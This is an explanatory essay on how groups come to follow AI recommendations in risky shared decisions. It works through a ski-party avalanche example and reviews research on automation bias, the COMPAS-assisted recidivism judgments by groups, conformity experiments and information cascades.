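# How groups defer to AI recommendations in risky shared decisions

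## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI recommendation is a prediction or a course of action that an AI system gives to people who make the final decision. Much of the research on these recommendations has studied people deciding alone. But juries, flight crews and climbing parties decide together, and their members can argue over a recommendation or use it to settle an argument. This raises the questions of how groups come to follow AI recommendations in risky decisions and whether following them increases or reduces the danger they face.

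Five friends on skis are at the foot of a snow slope. Snow fell two days ago and the wind has blown since. Jonas has a planning assistant on his phone, a chatbot that combines the regional avalanche bulletin with a map of slope angles, and it rates their route acceptable. Another party's tracks already run up the slope. Karin, who took an avalanche course some years ago, is content to go. Ruth isn't, because on the way from the car she saw a crack shoot through the snow ahead of her skis, which is a sign of an unstable layer. None of the others saw the crack, and she hasn't mentioned it yet. Everyone is looking at the phone, and they have to decide whether to go up, pick another route or go home.

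This is a risky shared decision because the five friends choose together, the same five bear the harm if they choose badly, and none of them knows how it will turn out. Their shared exposure makes this different from a person or panel deciding for somebody else. If Ruth gives in to the others, she risks her own life, whereas a juror who gives in to the other eleven goes home whatever the verdict. She can also refuse to go, an option that defendants and patients often lack when others decide for them, although splitting up on a mountain creates new dangers.

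### Where groups already receive AI advice

Few of the real settings meet that definition in full. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, describe a trial at the university hospital in Mainz, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet to recommend treatment for cancer patients. The patient, rather than the board, lives with the result. The board discussed 17 cases as usual and settled on a recommendation for each before seeing what two small language models, running on an ordinary notebook computer, had proposed. It changed its recommendation once, after one model identified a finding on a scan that nobody had yet checked. The ethics committee had permitted changes only where a model identified something the board had overlooked or misjudged, so one change in 17 cases is a poor measure of how far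 doctors would defer if they could change their recommendations freely.

Pilots share the risks of their decisions with their passengers, who have no say in them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists assistance to aircrew among the uses of AI that the industry is already exploring, and warns that operators may trust such systems too much or too little. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one such system, FOR-DEC AI, which was demonstrated at an agency event in Cologne that September but was still some way from routine airline use. Its makers designed it to help crews compare options and identify what they are unsure of. AI can also advise pilots without recommending a decision. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment on where to divert a flight,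 in which pilots overrelied less on a system that gave them continuous hints than on one that proposed an answer.

There is less evidence on investment committees. Shperlik (2026), in *Aware Super ramps up AI adoption across A$248bn portfolio*, reported that Australia's second-largest pension fund is integrating AI across its public and private assets, but a fund can do that without any committee voting on an AI recommendation.

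Outdoor groups are the closest match to the five friends. At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers spent a night stranded on Mount Shasta in California. According to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), they told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's chatbot Gemini for the route and packing list, and the office said Gemini had recommended far less food and water than they needed. They reached the summit at about 7 p.m., although the recommended turnaround time is noon. Peterson (2026), in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*, collected more cases and reported that the share of Grand Teton visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26 percent in about a year. Rescues haven't clearly risen with AI use. The Forest Service office on Mount Shasta was heading for an average year, and its manager,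 Nick Meyers, told Peterson that plenty of people arrive unprepared after doing no research at all.

### Counting how far a group follows

Stories like the one from Mount Shasta don't show how often groups follow advice, or how often they should have. To measure this, researchers count decisions. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people, alone or in groups of three, to predict with an algorithm's help whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They defined reliance as the share of all decisions in which the final choice matches the AI recommendation. Overreliance is the share of decisions with a wrong recommendation in which the final choice matches it. Underreliance is the share of decisions with a correct recommendation in which the final choice differs from it.

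Suppose the friends consult the assistant on ten mornings, each time about whether to go or stay. An avalanche forecaster later judges, from what anyone could have known at the time, that the assistant was right on seven mornings and wrong on three. A second group consults the same assistant on the same ten mornings.

| | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Reliance | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right decisions |
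|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five friends | 6 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 80% | 67% | 14% | 7 of 10 |
| The second party | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 80% | 33% | 0% | 9 of 10 |

Both parties followed the assistant eight times out of ten, but one decided much better than the other. The friends did no better than if they had copied the assistant every morning. Let p be the share of mornings on which the assistant is right, O overreliance (the share of wrong advice followed) and U underreliance (the share of right advice rejected). Reliance is then p(1 − U) + (1 − p)O, while the share of right decisions is p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O). Following more wrong advice raises reliance and lowers the share of right decisions, so we can't judge how well a group decides from a high reliance figure alone.

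The example includes a forecaster because the outcome of a ski run doesn't show whether the decision to ski was sound. An unstable slope often holds, so five people who ski down safely may still have chosen badly. Chiang and colleagues, by contrast, could look up whether each defendant had reoffended within two years.

Counting matches can also overstate the assistant's influence. If the friends had all wanted to go before Jonas took out his phone, their decision matches the assistant's advice but wasn't caused by it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten compared only the advice with the final decision, while another ten used measures that also account for people's initial views and exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The choice of measure changes the results a good deal. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026),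 which studied teams answering questions with AI help, reports overreliance of just 1.7 percent, but as a share of the cases where people were initially right. Chiang and colleagues calculate their rate from the cases where the AI was wrong, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

Of these 22 experiments, 20 tested lay people, often on unfamiliar tasks in which they had little stake. The results are a better guide to how people treat advice in general than to how an experienced party treats it on a slope it knows.

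### How a group can end up following

Overreliance is measured by results, whatever their cause. The friends might examine the snow thoroughly, reason well and still agree with a wrong recommendation. More often, something goes wrong in how they check the advice or treat one another.

People show *automation bias* when they rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, and so adopt its errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates two forms of it. If the friends go up on the assistant's word although Ruth has told them about the crack, they make an error of commission, because they act on a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. If nobody looks up and sees the heavy lip of snow over the route because the assistant didn't report it, they make an error of omission.

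*Social proof* means taking what other people do as evidence that it is right or safe. The tracks on the slope and Karin's readiness to go are both evidence of this kind. The inference is often sensible because other people may know something, but whoever made the tracks may also have relied on tracks left by someone else.

*Conformity* means moving one's stated judgment towards that of others, because of persuasion or social pressure. Ruth conforms if she says "fine, let's go" while still believing the slope is dangerous. Social proof plays no part in that case, because she has learned nothing about the snow from the others. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, treat groupthink, where members hardly reflect or decide for themselves any more, as the extreme form of conformity. People can also conform to AI advisers. In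 *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people switched their answers most when all the AI advisers on a panel agreed.

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act or check when others share the task. For example, five people can stand in front of a slope, each assuming that one of the other four has checked it properly. An AI assistant that seems to have checked the slope gives each of them another reason to assume the check has been done.

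*Group polarization* is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Four friends who mildly favour going may become enthusiastic after talking it over, but if they had started out mildly wary, the same discussion could have led them to go home. The direction depends on how the members lean at the start, so a recommendation that arrives before the discussion may help to set it.

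When five people follow a phone's recommendation up a slope, they may believe the phone, believe each other or merely be keeping quiet. More than one of these can be true at once, and an observer can't tell them apart by watching the group.

### Three comparisons that people often confuse

Whether AI advice is good for a group depends on what you compare the group with. Suppose the friends make the right choice on seven mornings in ten with the assistant, and would have done so on six without it. Karin, alone with the same assistant, would have chosen correctly on eight. Careful use of everything the five know between them, including Ruth's knowledge of the crack, would have led to the right choice on nine.

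The advice helped when compared with the same group working without AI, which is the comparison that matters to a party deciding whether to carry the assistant at all. The tumour board in Mainz allows a similar comparison within a single group, because it made one decision before seeing the advice and one after. Natali et al. (2026) distinguish group-first arrangements like this from AI-first ones. A board that decides first leaves a record of what it would have done without the advice. The five friends looked at Jonas's phone first, so nobody will know what they would have said about the snow without it. The same is true of the three hikers on Mount Shasta.

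The friends did worse than Karin did alone with the AI, scoring seven to Karin's eight. Both sides got the same advice and differed only in whether people worked in a group, so the comparison isolates how being in a group affects people's use of the advice. Chiang and colleagues made this comparison and found that groups relied on the algorithm more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Their result can't show whether either would have done better without the algorithm.

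Both the friends and Karin fall short of the best available decision, which is the one the group would have made if it had used the facts within its reach well. This is a stricter test than beating another group or a lone user. In the pool of cases that Chiang and colleagues used, the algorithm was right 56.7 percent of the time, so a group that always followed it would have scored 100 percent for reliance but been wrong in more than 40 percent of cases.

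### Deferring to advice and taking risks

Deferring to the assistant is easily confused with recklessness because, in the skiing example, it means accepting the danger. But if the assistant had rated the route unacceptable, the most deferential group would have gone home, and the group that overruled the assistant would be on the slope. The friends would miss a good day's skiing if they relied too much on cautious advice, but they could die if they relied on it too little.

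For choices that come in degrees, such as how steep a slope to ski or how much of a pension to put into shares, a little algebra separates deference from its effect on risk. Let r be the risk the group would take without advice, a the risk of the recommended course, and w the group's deference, measured as the weight it gives the advice, from 0 if it ignores the advice to 1 if it adopts it fully. The group then takes a risk of (1 − w)r + wa, so the advice changes its risk by w(a − r). More deference increases the risk if the advice is riskier than the group's own choice would have been (a > r) and reduces it if the advice is more cautious (a < r).

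Experiments with individuals show both kinds of movement. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), two AI models recommended different pension portfolios from identical information, and about 37 percent of the difference between the recommendations carried through to people's choices, including how much risk they took. That figure corresponds to w, and it would be the same whichever model had recommended the riskier portfolio. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that clinicians deferred to AI advice about what to avoid. When the AI's list of treatments to avoid wrongly included a good one, 4.1 percent of clinicians chose it, compared with 15.5 percent of those who had no AI advice. Similarly, a party that stays off one slope because an AI warned against it can end up on a worse one.

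## Whether groups follow AI recommendations more than individuals do

Groups may defer to a recommendation more or less than individuals do. In a study by Chiang and colleagues, groups deferred more, but in a simulated cockpit experiment, pairs followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did. In a third experiment, which used logic puzzles, bad advice misled people working alone more often than it misled groups.

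### Two-person crews in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists studied this question well before chatbots existed. By the late 1990s, flight computers were navigating, calculating fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. Experiments had shown that people who used such aids alone often repeated the aids' mistakes. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether a second crew member would catch the computer's mistakes.

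Skitka had 144 students fly four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the other 96 in crews of two. The pilot kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. An automated monitor announced these events and gave the pilot instructions. It missed six events and issued six wrong instructions, so each crew had six chances to make an error of omission and six to make an error of commission. She told everyone that the monitor could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. The co-pilots had to watch the instruments too, while working through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

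Skitka et al. (2000) reported in *Automation bias and errors* that teams and solo performers were equally prone to errors of omission and commission. Participants averaged 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission, and adding a second person made no detectable difference to either number.

Training did reduce errors of commission. Skitka told some crews that they could check the monitor's instructions against the instruments and others that they must. A third set of crews learned about people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids, the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. These crews made 2.59 errors of commission on average, compared with 3.84 for crews told they could check and 3.31 for crews told they must. No form of training reduced errors of omission, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error.

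Two people watching independently should have missed far fewer events than one. An average of 1.85 omissions in six is a rate of about 31 percent. If two people each miss an event at that rate and their lapses are unrelated, both miss it less than 10 percent of the time, so a crew would average about 0.6 errors. With 48 crews in each group, Skitka could easily have missed a benefit of half an error, but was unlikely to miss one this large. The co-pilots evidently weren't an independent check. They had arithmetic to do, some events may have been easy for anyone to miss, and in a companion study of solo operators, those who felt that the monitor relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

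Skitka's monitor was simple by current standards. It displayed no reasons, and the crew could check whether it was right by glancing at the gauges, so they had nothing to debate. Many AI recommendations, however, concern questions that a group can't settle by checking an instrument.

### Groups that judged defendants with an algorithm

Chiang and colleagues asked 326 participants, recruited on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants read profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, along with predictions from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that courts in several American states have used. They first judged practice cases, where they were told the right answers and scored about as well as COMPAS, and then judged six more without feedback. Ninety-three people worked alone. The others formed 92 groups, which discussed each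 case in a chatroom and could move on only when every member had selected the same answer. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct prediction.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 60% | 73% |
| Overreliance | 53% | 68% |
| Underreliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences between groups and individuals in reliance, overreliance and underreliance are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Groups accepted 13 percentage points more of the right recommendations than individuals did, and 15 points more of the wrong ones. At those rates, groups are more accurate than individuals only if the algorithm is right more than about 54 percent of the time (0.15 divided by 0.28), and COMPAS was barely above that. If people had responded the same way to an algorithm that was right 90 percent of the time, groups would have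 been ten percentage points more accurate than individuals.

In a pilot study without any advice, people's answers matched the COMPAS prediction only 42.3 percent of the time, so the high reliance wasn't just because people already agreed with the algorithm.

The chat logs give some idea of how the groups came to follow the algorithm. Many started by discussing its prediction, and one group's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Some groups spent the whole discussion arguing over whether the prediction made sense, while in others people worked out their own view and then cited the algorithm in support. Some never mentioned it. When members couldn't agree, they sometimes used it as a tiebreaker. In one case, about a man who had stolen a car, one person thought he might reoffend and another said he wouldn't. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just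 go with the machine." The first person then said they would go with whatever the others thought.

Groups could also overrule the algorithm quickly. When one member objected that a defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, the other two dropped the algorithm's prediction at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the recommendation when opinions are weak and divided, and reject it when someone is sure. The confidence ratings fit this idea. Members of groups that correctly overturned a recommendation rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals who did the same. The researchers found no reliable difference in confidence between groups and individuals in the other situations.

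Some of the groups' extra reliance on the algorithm, however, may come from seeing its prediction repeatedly. The first message in every group's chatroom came from a "risk analysis bot" that restated the prediction, and some members later reposted it. People working alone had no chatroom and saw the prediction only beside the profile. They might also have relied on it more if their interface had repeated it.

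At the end, participants learned the right answers and divided the credit or blame among themselves, the algorithm and any teammates. A score of 1 means an equal share. For correct decisions, group members gave the algorithm slightly more credit than individuals did (0.96 versus 0.89) and themselves slightly less (1.01 versus 1.10). For wrong decisions, group members and individuals assigned the algorithm about the same blame.

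Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. The gap was smaller for groups even though following COMPAS more might be expected to copy more of its racial bias. In the pool of cases, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4 percent of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend and 11.1 percent of the white ones. Groups and individuals didn't differ significantly on other measures of fairness.

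### How much of the gap vote-counting could produce

A group can follow an algorithm more than an individual does, even if no member trusts the algorithm more, simply because of how the group turns several opinions into one. The following calculation illustrates how large this effect could be and is not a reanalysis of the experiment.

Suppose each person follows a wrong recommendation with probability p = 0.53, the rate for individuals, and three people decide independently, then go with the majority. The group follows the wrong recommendation if all three do, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is 0.149 + 0.396 = 0.545. Majority voting therefore adds only 1.5 percentage points, a tenth of the gap that Chiang and colleagues found.

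However, 43 of the 92 groups had only two members instead of the planned three, because people dropped out or the researchers removed them for being idle. Two people who disagree have no majority. If pairs settle every disagreement by going with the algorithm, they reject a wrong recommendation only when both members do, so they follow it with probability 1 − 0.47² = 0.78.

With 49 groups of three at 0.545 and 43 pairs at 0.78, the average probability of following a wrong recommendation is 0.65. Individuals followed right recommendations 63 percent of the time. By the same calculation, a majority of three would follow them with probability 0.69 and a pair with probability 0.86, for an average of 0.77.

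| | Individuals | Groups, observed | Groups, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 53% | 68% | 65% |
| Right advice followed | 63% | 76% | 77% |

The match is surprisingly close for such a crude model, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption about pairs. If pairs settled their disagreements by coin toss, they would follow wrong advice 53 percent of the time, the same rate as individuals, and the calculated figure for all groups would fall to 54 percent. Chiang and colleagues pooled pairs and trios in their results. Comparing pairs with trios would test the model directly, because it predicts that pairs follow the algorithm much more than trios do.

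The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that all wrong recommendations are equally convincing. Suppose half of them convince 90 percent of people and the other half convince only 16 percent. Individuals still follow 53 percent on average, but groups of three that decide by majority vote follow 97 percent of the convincing ones and 7 percent of the others. Their average is 52 percent, slightly lower than that of individuals. For pairs who defer to the algorithm when they disagree, the average drops from 78 to 64 percent, because people disagree less when cases are clear-cut. The calculated average for all groups is then about 58 percent, which accounts for a third of the gap instead of most of it.

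A different mix of cases can raise the majority figure only slightly. For any p, 3p² − 2p³ is at most 1.125p, because the difference, 2p(p − 0.75)², is never negative. So if individuals follow 53 percent of wrong advice, independent majorities of three can follow at most 60 percent of it, however the difficulty varies. Reaching 68 percent requires something else, such as members influencing one another or letting the algorithm break ties.

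Some evidence contradicts the tiebreaker explanation. Chiang and colleagues used predictions people had made without advice, before the main task, to work out how much each person's judgment depended on the defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. Groups whose members differed sharply presumably had more disagreements to settle, so they should have turned to the algorithm more. Instead they followed it 60 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the more uniform groups, and were no more accurate. Perhaps a diverse group is more likely to include somebody with a strong objection. But only 13 groups counted as diverse, compared with 79 that didn't, and the researchers warn against reading much into the result.

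Research on consumers supports the idea that people value an algorithm as a neutral party. *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies in which people chose between a human and an algorithmic recommender. The usual reluctance to use the algorithm was weaker when people decided with someone else, because they then cared more about neutrality. They were also more likely to choose the algorithm when the partners had different goals. These studies looked at which adviser people chose, not whether they followed it when it was wrong, so they don't show whether people over-rely on algorithms. They do suggest that deferring to an algorithm in joint decisions appeals to more people than a few crowdworkers who wanted to finish a task.

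### Groups that solved logic puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found less automation bias in groups than in individuals. Twenty-two master's students worked alone with an AI adviser, while others worked with it in groups of four. They all attempted 19 logic puzzles, such as picking out the pair of numbers that doesn't belong in a list. The adviser was a mock chatbot with scripted answers and explanations. Its first nine answers were right, to give participants reason to trust it, and six of the remaining ten were wrong.

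Each student first had a minute to answer privately. The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people started with a right answer and ended with a wrong one after bad advice. This bias was significantly lower in groups than among individuals. There was no significant difference in how often they made the opposite mistake of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Individuals ended up solving 69 percent of the puzzles, barely more than the adviser's 68 percent. Groups solved between 75 and 79 percent, depending on when they saw the advice, though neither figure was significantly better than the adviser's.

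This is a very small experiment. The paper reports six groups, but its error counts and test statistics fit seven, three of which saw the AI's advice first and four of which talked first. With so few groups, one strong puzzle-solver could noticeably change the results.

The AI-first groups saw the advice straight after answering privately and then had two minutes to discuss it. The group-first groups discussed the puzzle for one minute, settled on an answer, and then had one minute to consider the advice and decide. Everyone had three minutes in total, but the AI-first groups had twice as long to discuss the advice, so it is impossible to separate the effect of seeing the advice earlier from the effect of having more time to discuss it.

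Group-first groups abandoned right answers after wrong advice less often than AI-first groups, but they also rejected right advice more often. Natali and colleagues suggest that talking first had fixed their opinions, and that a minute wasn't long enough to reconsider them. The AI-first groups scored four percentage points higher, a difference of little more than two puzzles across three groups.

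The group-first arrangement shows how much discussion achieves without advice. Combining the members' private answers, weighted by confidence, would have given 38 errors across the four groups. The groups made 32 errors after a minute's discussion, and 19 after another minute with the AI's advice. Natali and colleagues conclude that deliberation with peers improves people's performance the most, but here the minute with advice removed more than twice as many errors as the discussion before it. The extra discussion time may explain some of that improvement.

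### Pairs who answered before they saw the advice

Committing to an answer before seeing AI advice doesn't guarantee that people use the advice well. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, asked 128 pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes, given limits on time and money. Each person chose privately, then compared choices with their partner in a chat. After that, the pair saw an AI's suggestion and agreed on a final route. Each pair did this three times, and the AI was wrong once.

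Some pairs had exact information about matters such as traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities. Pairs with exact information agreed with the AI 65 percent of the time and chose the best route 91 percent of the time. With uncertain information, agreement fell to 43 percent and accuracy to 51 percent, although the researchers had thought uncertainty might make people rely on the AI more. Pairs with uncertain information also took longer to decide after seeing the advice. Giving pairs eight factors to weigh instead of four also lowered accuracy, but had no significant effect on agreement with the AI.

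These averages limit how much wrong advice the pairs can have followed. Let O be overreliance, and let c be the share of tasks with wrong advice that the pairs got right. When the AI is right, agreeing with it and choosing correctly are the same, so accuracy minus agreement equals (c − O)/3, and c can't be more than 1 − O. With exact information, the pairs therefore followed at most 11 percent of the wrong suggestions. With uncertain information, they must have rejected more than a third of the correct suggestions. Their main problem was underreliance, whereas the groups that judged defendants relied too much on the AI. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju didn't test lone people with the AI, so it isn't clear whether working in pairs contributed to the underreliance.

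Other experiments on timing show a similar trade-off. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. Teams that got the advice early adopted it more readily and made better decisions, but they put less effort into working out together how the factors related to the outcome. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that when people working alone got AI input later, and only in selected cases, they followed wrong advice less often but also disregarded correct advice more often. Since this also happens to people working alone, the lower automation bias of the group-first groups in the puzzle experiment may have little to do with group discussion.

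### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious difference between the experiments is whether anybody could prove the advice wrong. A student who has solved a number puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, and one such person in four may be enough. Nobody in Chiang's chatrooms could prove that a defendant would stay out of trouble, so the algorithm became a convenient way to end the argument. In the cockpit, the gauges always showed that the monitor was wrong, but somebody had to look at them and speak up. The five friends at the foot of the slope are most like the groups judging defendants, because Ruth can describe the crack she saw but can't prove that the slope will slide.

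It also matters whether members answer privately before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the puzzle experiment, each of the four members had written down an answer before the AI's appeared, so if any of them had got it right, the group had an alternative to consider. The groups judging defendants saw the recommendation together with the case, so some members may never have formed a view of their own.

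The number of options also affects how readily a group follows the advice. When there are only two possible answers, any disagreement means that someone sides with the algorithm, and a group that wants to finish can adopt that person's answer. With four answers to a puzzle or ten routes to choose from, two people can disagree with both each other and the AI. Chiang and colleagues also required everyone in a group to choose the same answer before continuing, so a member who disagreed with the algorithm had to persuade the others or give in. A group allowed to record a split decision might have relied on the algorithm less.

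The experiments also measured different things. Chiang's overreliance includes cases in which people would have been wrong anyway. There must have been many of these, since people in the pilot study were right only 47.5 percent of the time without advice. Natali's automation bias includes only cases in which people gave up a right answer. Both results could be true if discussion makes a group more likely to follow the algorithm when its members don't know the answer, but less likely to give up a right answer that someone can defend.

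The adviser's accuracy doesn't explain the pattern as easily. COMPAS was right less often than the scripted chatbot, yet groups were more deferential than individuals only with COMPAS. What people knew about the adviser may have mattered more. Chiang's participants had seen from the practice cases that COMPAS was about as good as they were, while the puzzle-solvers got a run of good answers from the chatbot and then a series of bad ones.

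Chance is a bigger worry for the puzzle experiment, with its six or seven groups, than for Chiang's, with 92. But Chiang's comparison wasn't fully random either. Of the 93 people who worked alone, 22 had been meant for the group condition and were moved after waiting more than five minutes for partners. They may have differed from the rest, for example because they logged on at a quiet time, but they are very unlikely to have produced the result. If the other 71 had followed the algorithm as often as the groups did, 73 percent of the time, the 22 would have had to follow it only 18 percent of the time to bring the average down to 60. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two conditions in the practice cases. The effect of losing members from 43 groups is harder to judge, since those who stayed may have been more patient, or keener to agree.

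More recent work with real teams hasn't settled whether groups follow AI recommendations more than individuals do. Teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* tended to be a little too cautious with their AI advisers, and being good at the questions didn't make a team good at judging when to use the AI. The experiment didn't compare teams with people playing alone. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in a child protection agency where the law requires small teams to make the decisions, so the researchers couldn't compare teams with individuals either. Instead, they compared teams of different sizes, since team size varied from day to day, mostly between four and six. The algorithm seemed to help larger teams more, but the differences couldn't be distinguished from chance.

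According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The experiments with groups varied all three, and mostly used strangers or students who could lose at most a bonus. None of them shows how five friends would treat a recommendation when their own lives depend on it.

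## How agreement among people and AI systems creates pressure to conform

If everyone else at the foot of the slope seems happy to go, each of the five friends has two reasons to agree. The others may have noticed something about the snow, and objecting could spoil the day. Psychologists call it informational conformity when people learn from others' answers, and normative conformity when people go along to avoid the unpleasantness of disagreeing. An AI recommendation to go can strengthen both, because it looks like one more opinion in favour and because Ruth, if she objects, has to contradict the AI as well as her four friends.

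### Asch's line experiments

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for Asch. The real subject sat near the end, and in 12 of the 18 rounds he heard the others give the same wrong answer. People judging such lines without pressure make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time, but under this pressure the 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time.

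Asch found both kinds of conformity when he interviewed the subjects. Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others hadn't wanted to spoil his results, or thought they had a defect they must hide. Many suspected that the rest were following whoever had answered first, but went along anyway. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists retell their classic findings, rightly points out that roughly two-thirds of the answers in the critical rounds were independent.

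Asch then varied the number of people who opposed the subject:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 31.2% |

Adding opponents beyond the third made little difference, but breaking the majority's unanimity made a large one. With one partner who answered correctly, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who judged the lines less accurately than the majority brought errors down to 9 percent. But when a partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, errors rose to about the level of subjects who had never had a partner. If one of the friends backs Ruth and then changes his mind, she may be no better off than if he had said nothing.

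In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with students in Bern, who gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time, or 25 percent if they earned a Swiss franc for each right one. Higher stakes may not always make people more independent, though. Franzen and Mader cite an earlier, small experiment in which payment halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. Informational conformity would explain this, because people who badly want to be right have more reason to copy others when they can't tell for themselves, as can happen with a hard task like judging snow.

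To separate the two kinds of conformity, researchers can let the subject answer privately after hearing the others. He can still learn from them but no longer has to contradict them publicly, so any drop in conformity shows how much of it was normative. According to *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, singling out one person to answer in private may itself affect the result.

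All these experiments put one real person among actors told not to change their minds. In a real group, a dissenter can win the argument, as one did in a chatroom that Chiang and colleagues studied.

### How people can rationally ignore what they know

A group can agree on the wrong answer even if nobody in it minds disagreeing. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can happen through an informational cascade. A cascade begins when earlier people's choices outweigh a person's own information, so that it is in that person's interest to make the same choice whatever that information is.

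Suppose the friends have no phone, and the slope is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has privately noticed one sign of whether the snow is safe, and such signs are right 70 percent of the time. They speak in turn, saying only "go" or "stay", and each wants only to be right.

Jonas speaks first. His sign is good, so he says "go", and the others can infer what he saw. Karin speaks next. If her sign is good too, she says "go". If it is bad, it exactly cancels Jonas's, so she tosses a coin. She says "go", but the others can't tell whether she saw a good sign or tossed a coin.

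Ruth is third, and her sign is bad. If the slope is safe, the chance of hearing two people say "go" is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.595. If it is dangerous, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 0.195. After hearing them, the odds are about 3 to 1 that the slope is safe, a probability of 75 percent. Her own bad sign lowers this to 57 percent. The slope is still more likely to be safe than dangerous, so she says "go".

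Ruth would have said "go" whatever she had seen, so the last two friends learn nothing from her answer. They are in the same position she was in, so they say "go" too. All five now agree, but this justifies only the 75 percent confidence that Jonas and Karin had already established. The fifth speaker would be right on 75 percent of such mornings. If all five had instead written down their own signs and gone with the majority, they would have been right on 84 percent.

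Cascades are fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress, because the people in them are never very sure. If Ruth describes her bad sign instead of just saying "go", the fourth friend starts from a 57 percent probability that the slope is safe. If his sign is also bad, that probability falls to 36 percent and he says "stay". People soon stop learning from one another when they share only their conclusions and not their evidence.

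An assistant that speaks first can start a cascade immediately. If it is right 80 percent of the time and rates the slope safe, a friend who has seen one bad sign should still think the slope is 63 percent likely to be safe. The first friend to speak therefore says "go" whatever they have seen, and the other four friends' answers add no information about the slope.

In the model, missing a run is as bad a mistake as being caught in an avalanche. Nobody should ski a slope that is only 57 percent likely to be safe, so sensible friends would need far more reassurance before ignoring a bad sign. A crack shooting through the snow is also much stronger evidence than the signs in this example. If Ruth has seen one and still says "go", she is more likely to be giving in, as some of Asch's students did, than to be part of a rational cascade.

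### When five opinions come from one source

Suppose again that the slope is as likely to be safe as dangerous. Five advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, judge it independently, and all five call it safe. Each opinion multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.7/0.3, so five multiply them by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69. The probability that the slope is safe is therefore about 69/70, or 98.6 percent.

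Now suppose that the five opinions come from the friends, who all asked the same assistant at breakfast and are repeating what it told them. The assistant is right 70 percent of the time. Its answer multiplies the odds by 7/3 once, however many people repeat it, so the probability is 70 percent. The chance that the slope is dangerous is 30 percent instead of 1.4 percent, about 21 times as high. In between are groups in which some people checked for themselves:

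| Independent sources behind five yeses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the slope is safe | 70% | 84% | 93% | 97% | 98.6% |

The friends can easily mistake one source for five independent opinions. One says the route looks fine, another says the wind can't have loaded that side much, and a third says she had been thinking the same. They each sound as if they had thought it through themselves. Nobody mentions that the idea came from the phone, and some may have forgotten that it did.

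The mistake also makes the group too quick to dismiss contrary evidence. Suppose a crack like Ruth's is nine times as likely to appear on a dangerous slope as on a safe one. After she tells the friends about the crack, they will still think the slope is 88 percent likely to be safe if they count their agreement as five opinions, but only 21 percent likely if they count it as one.

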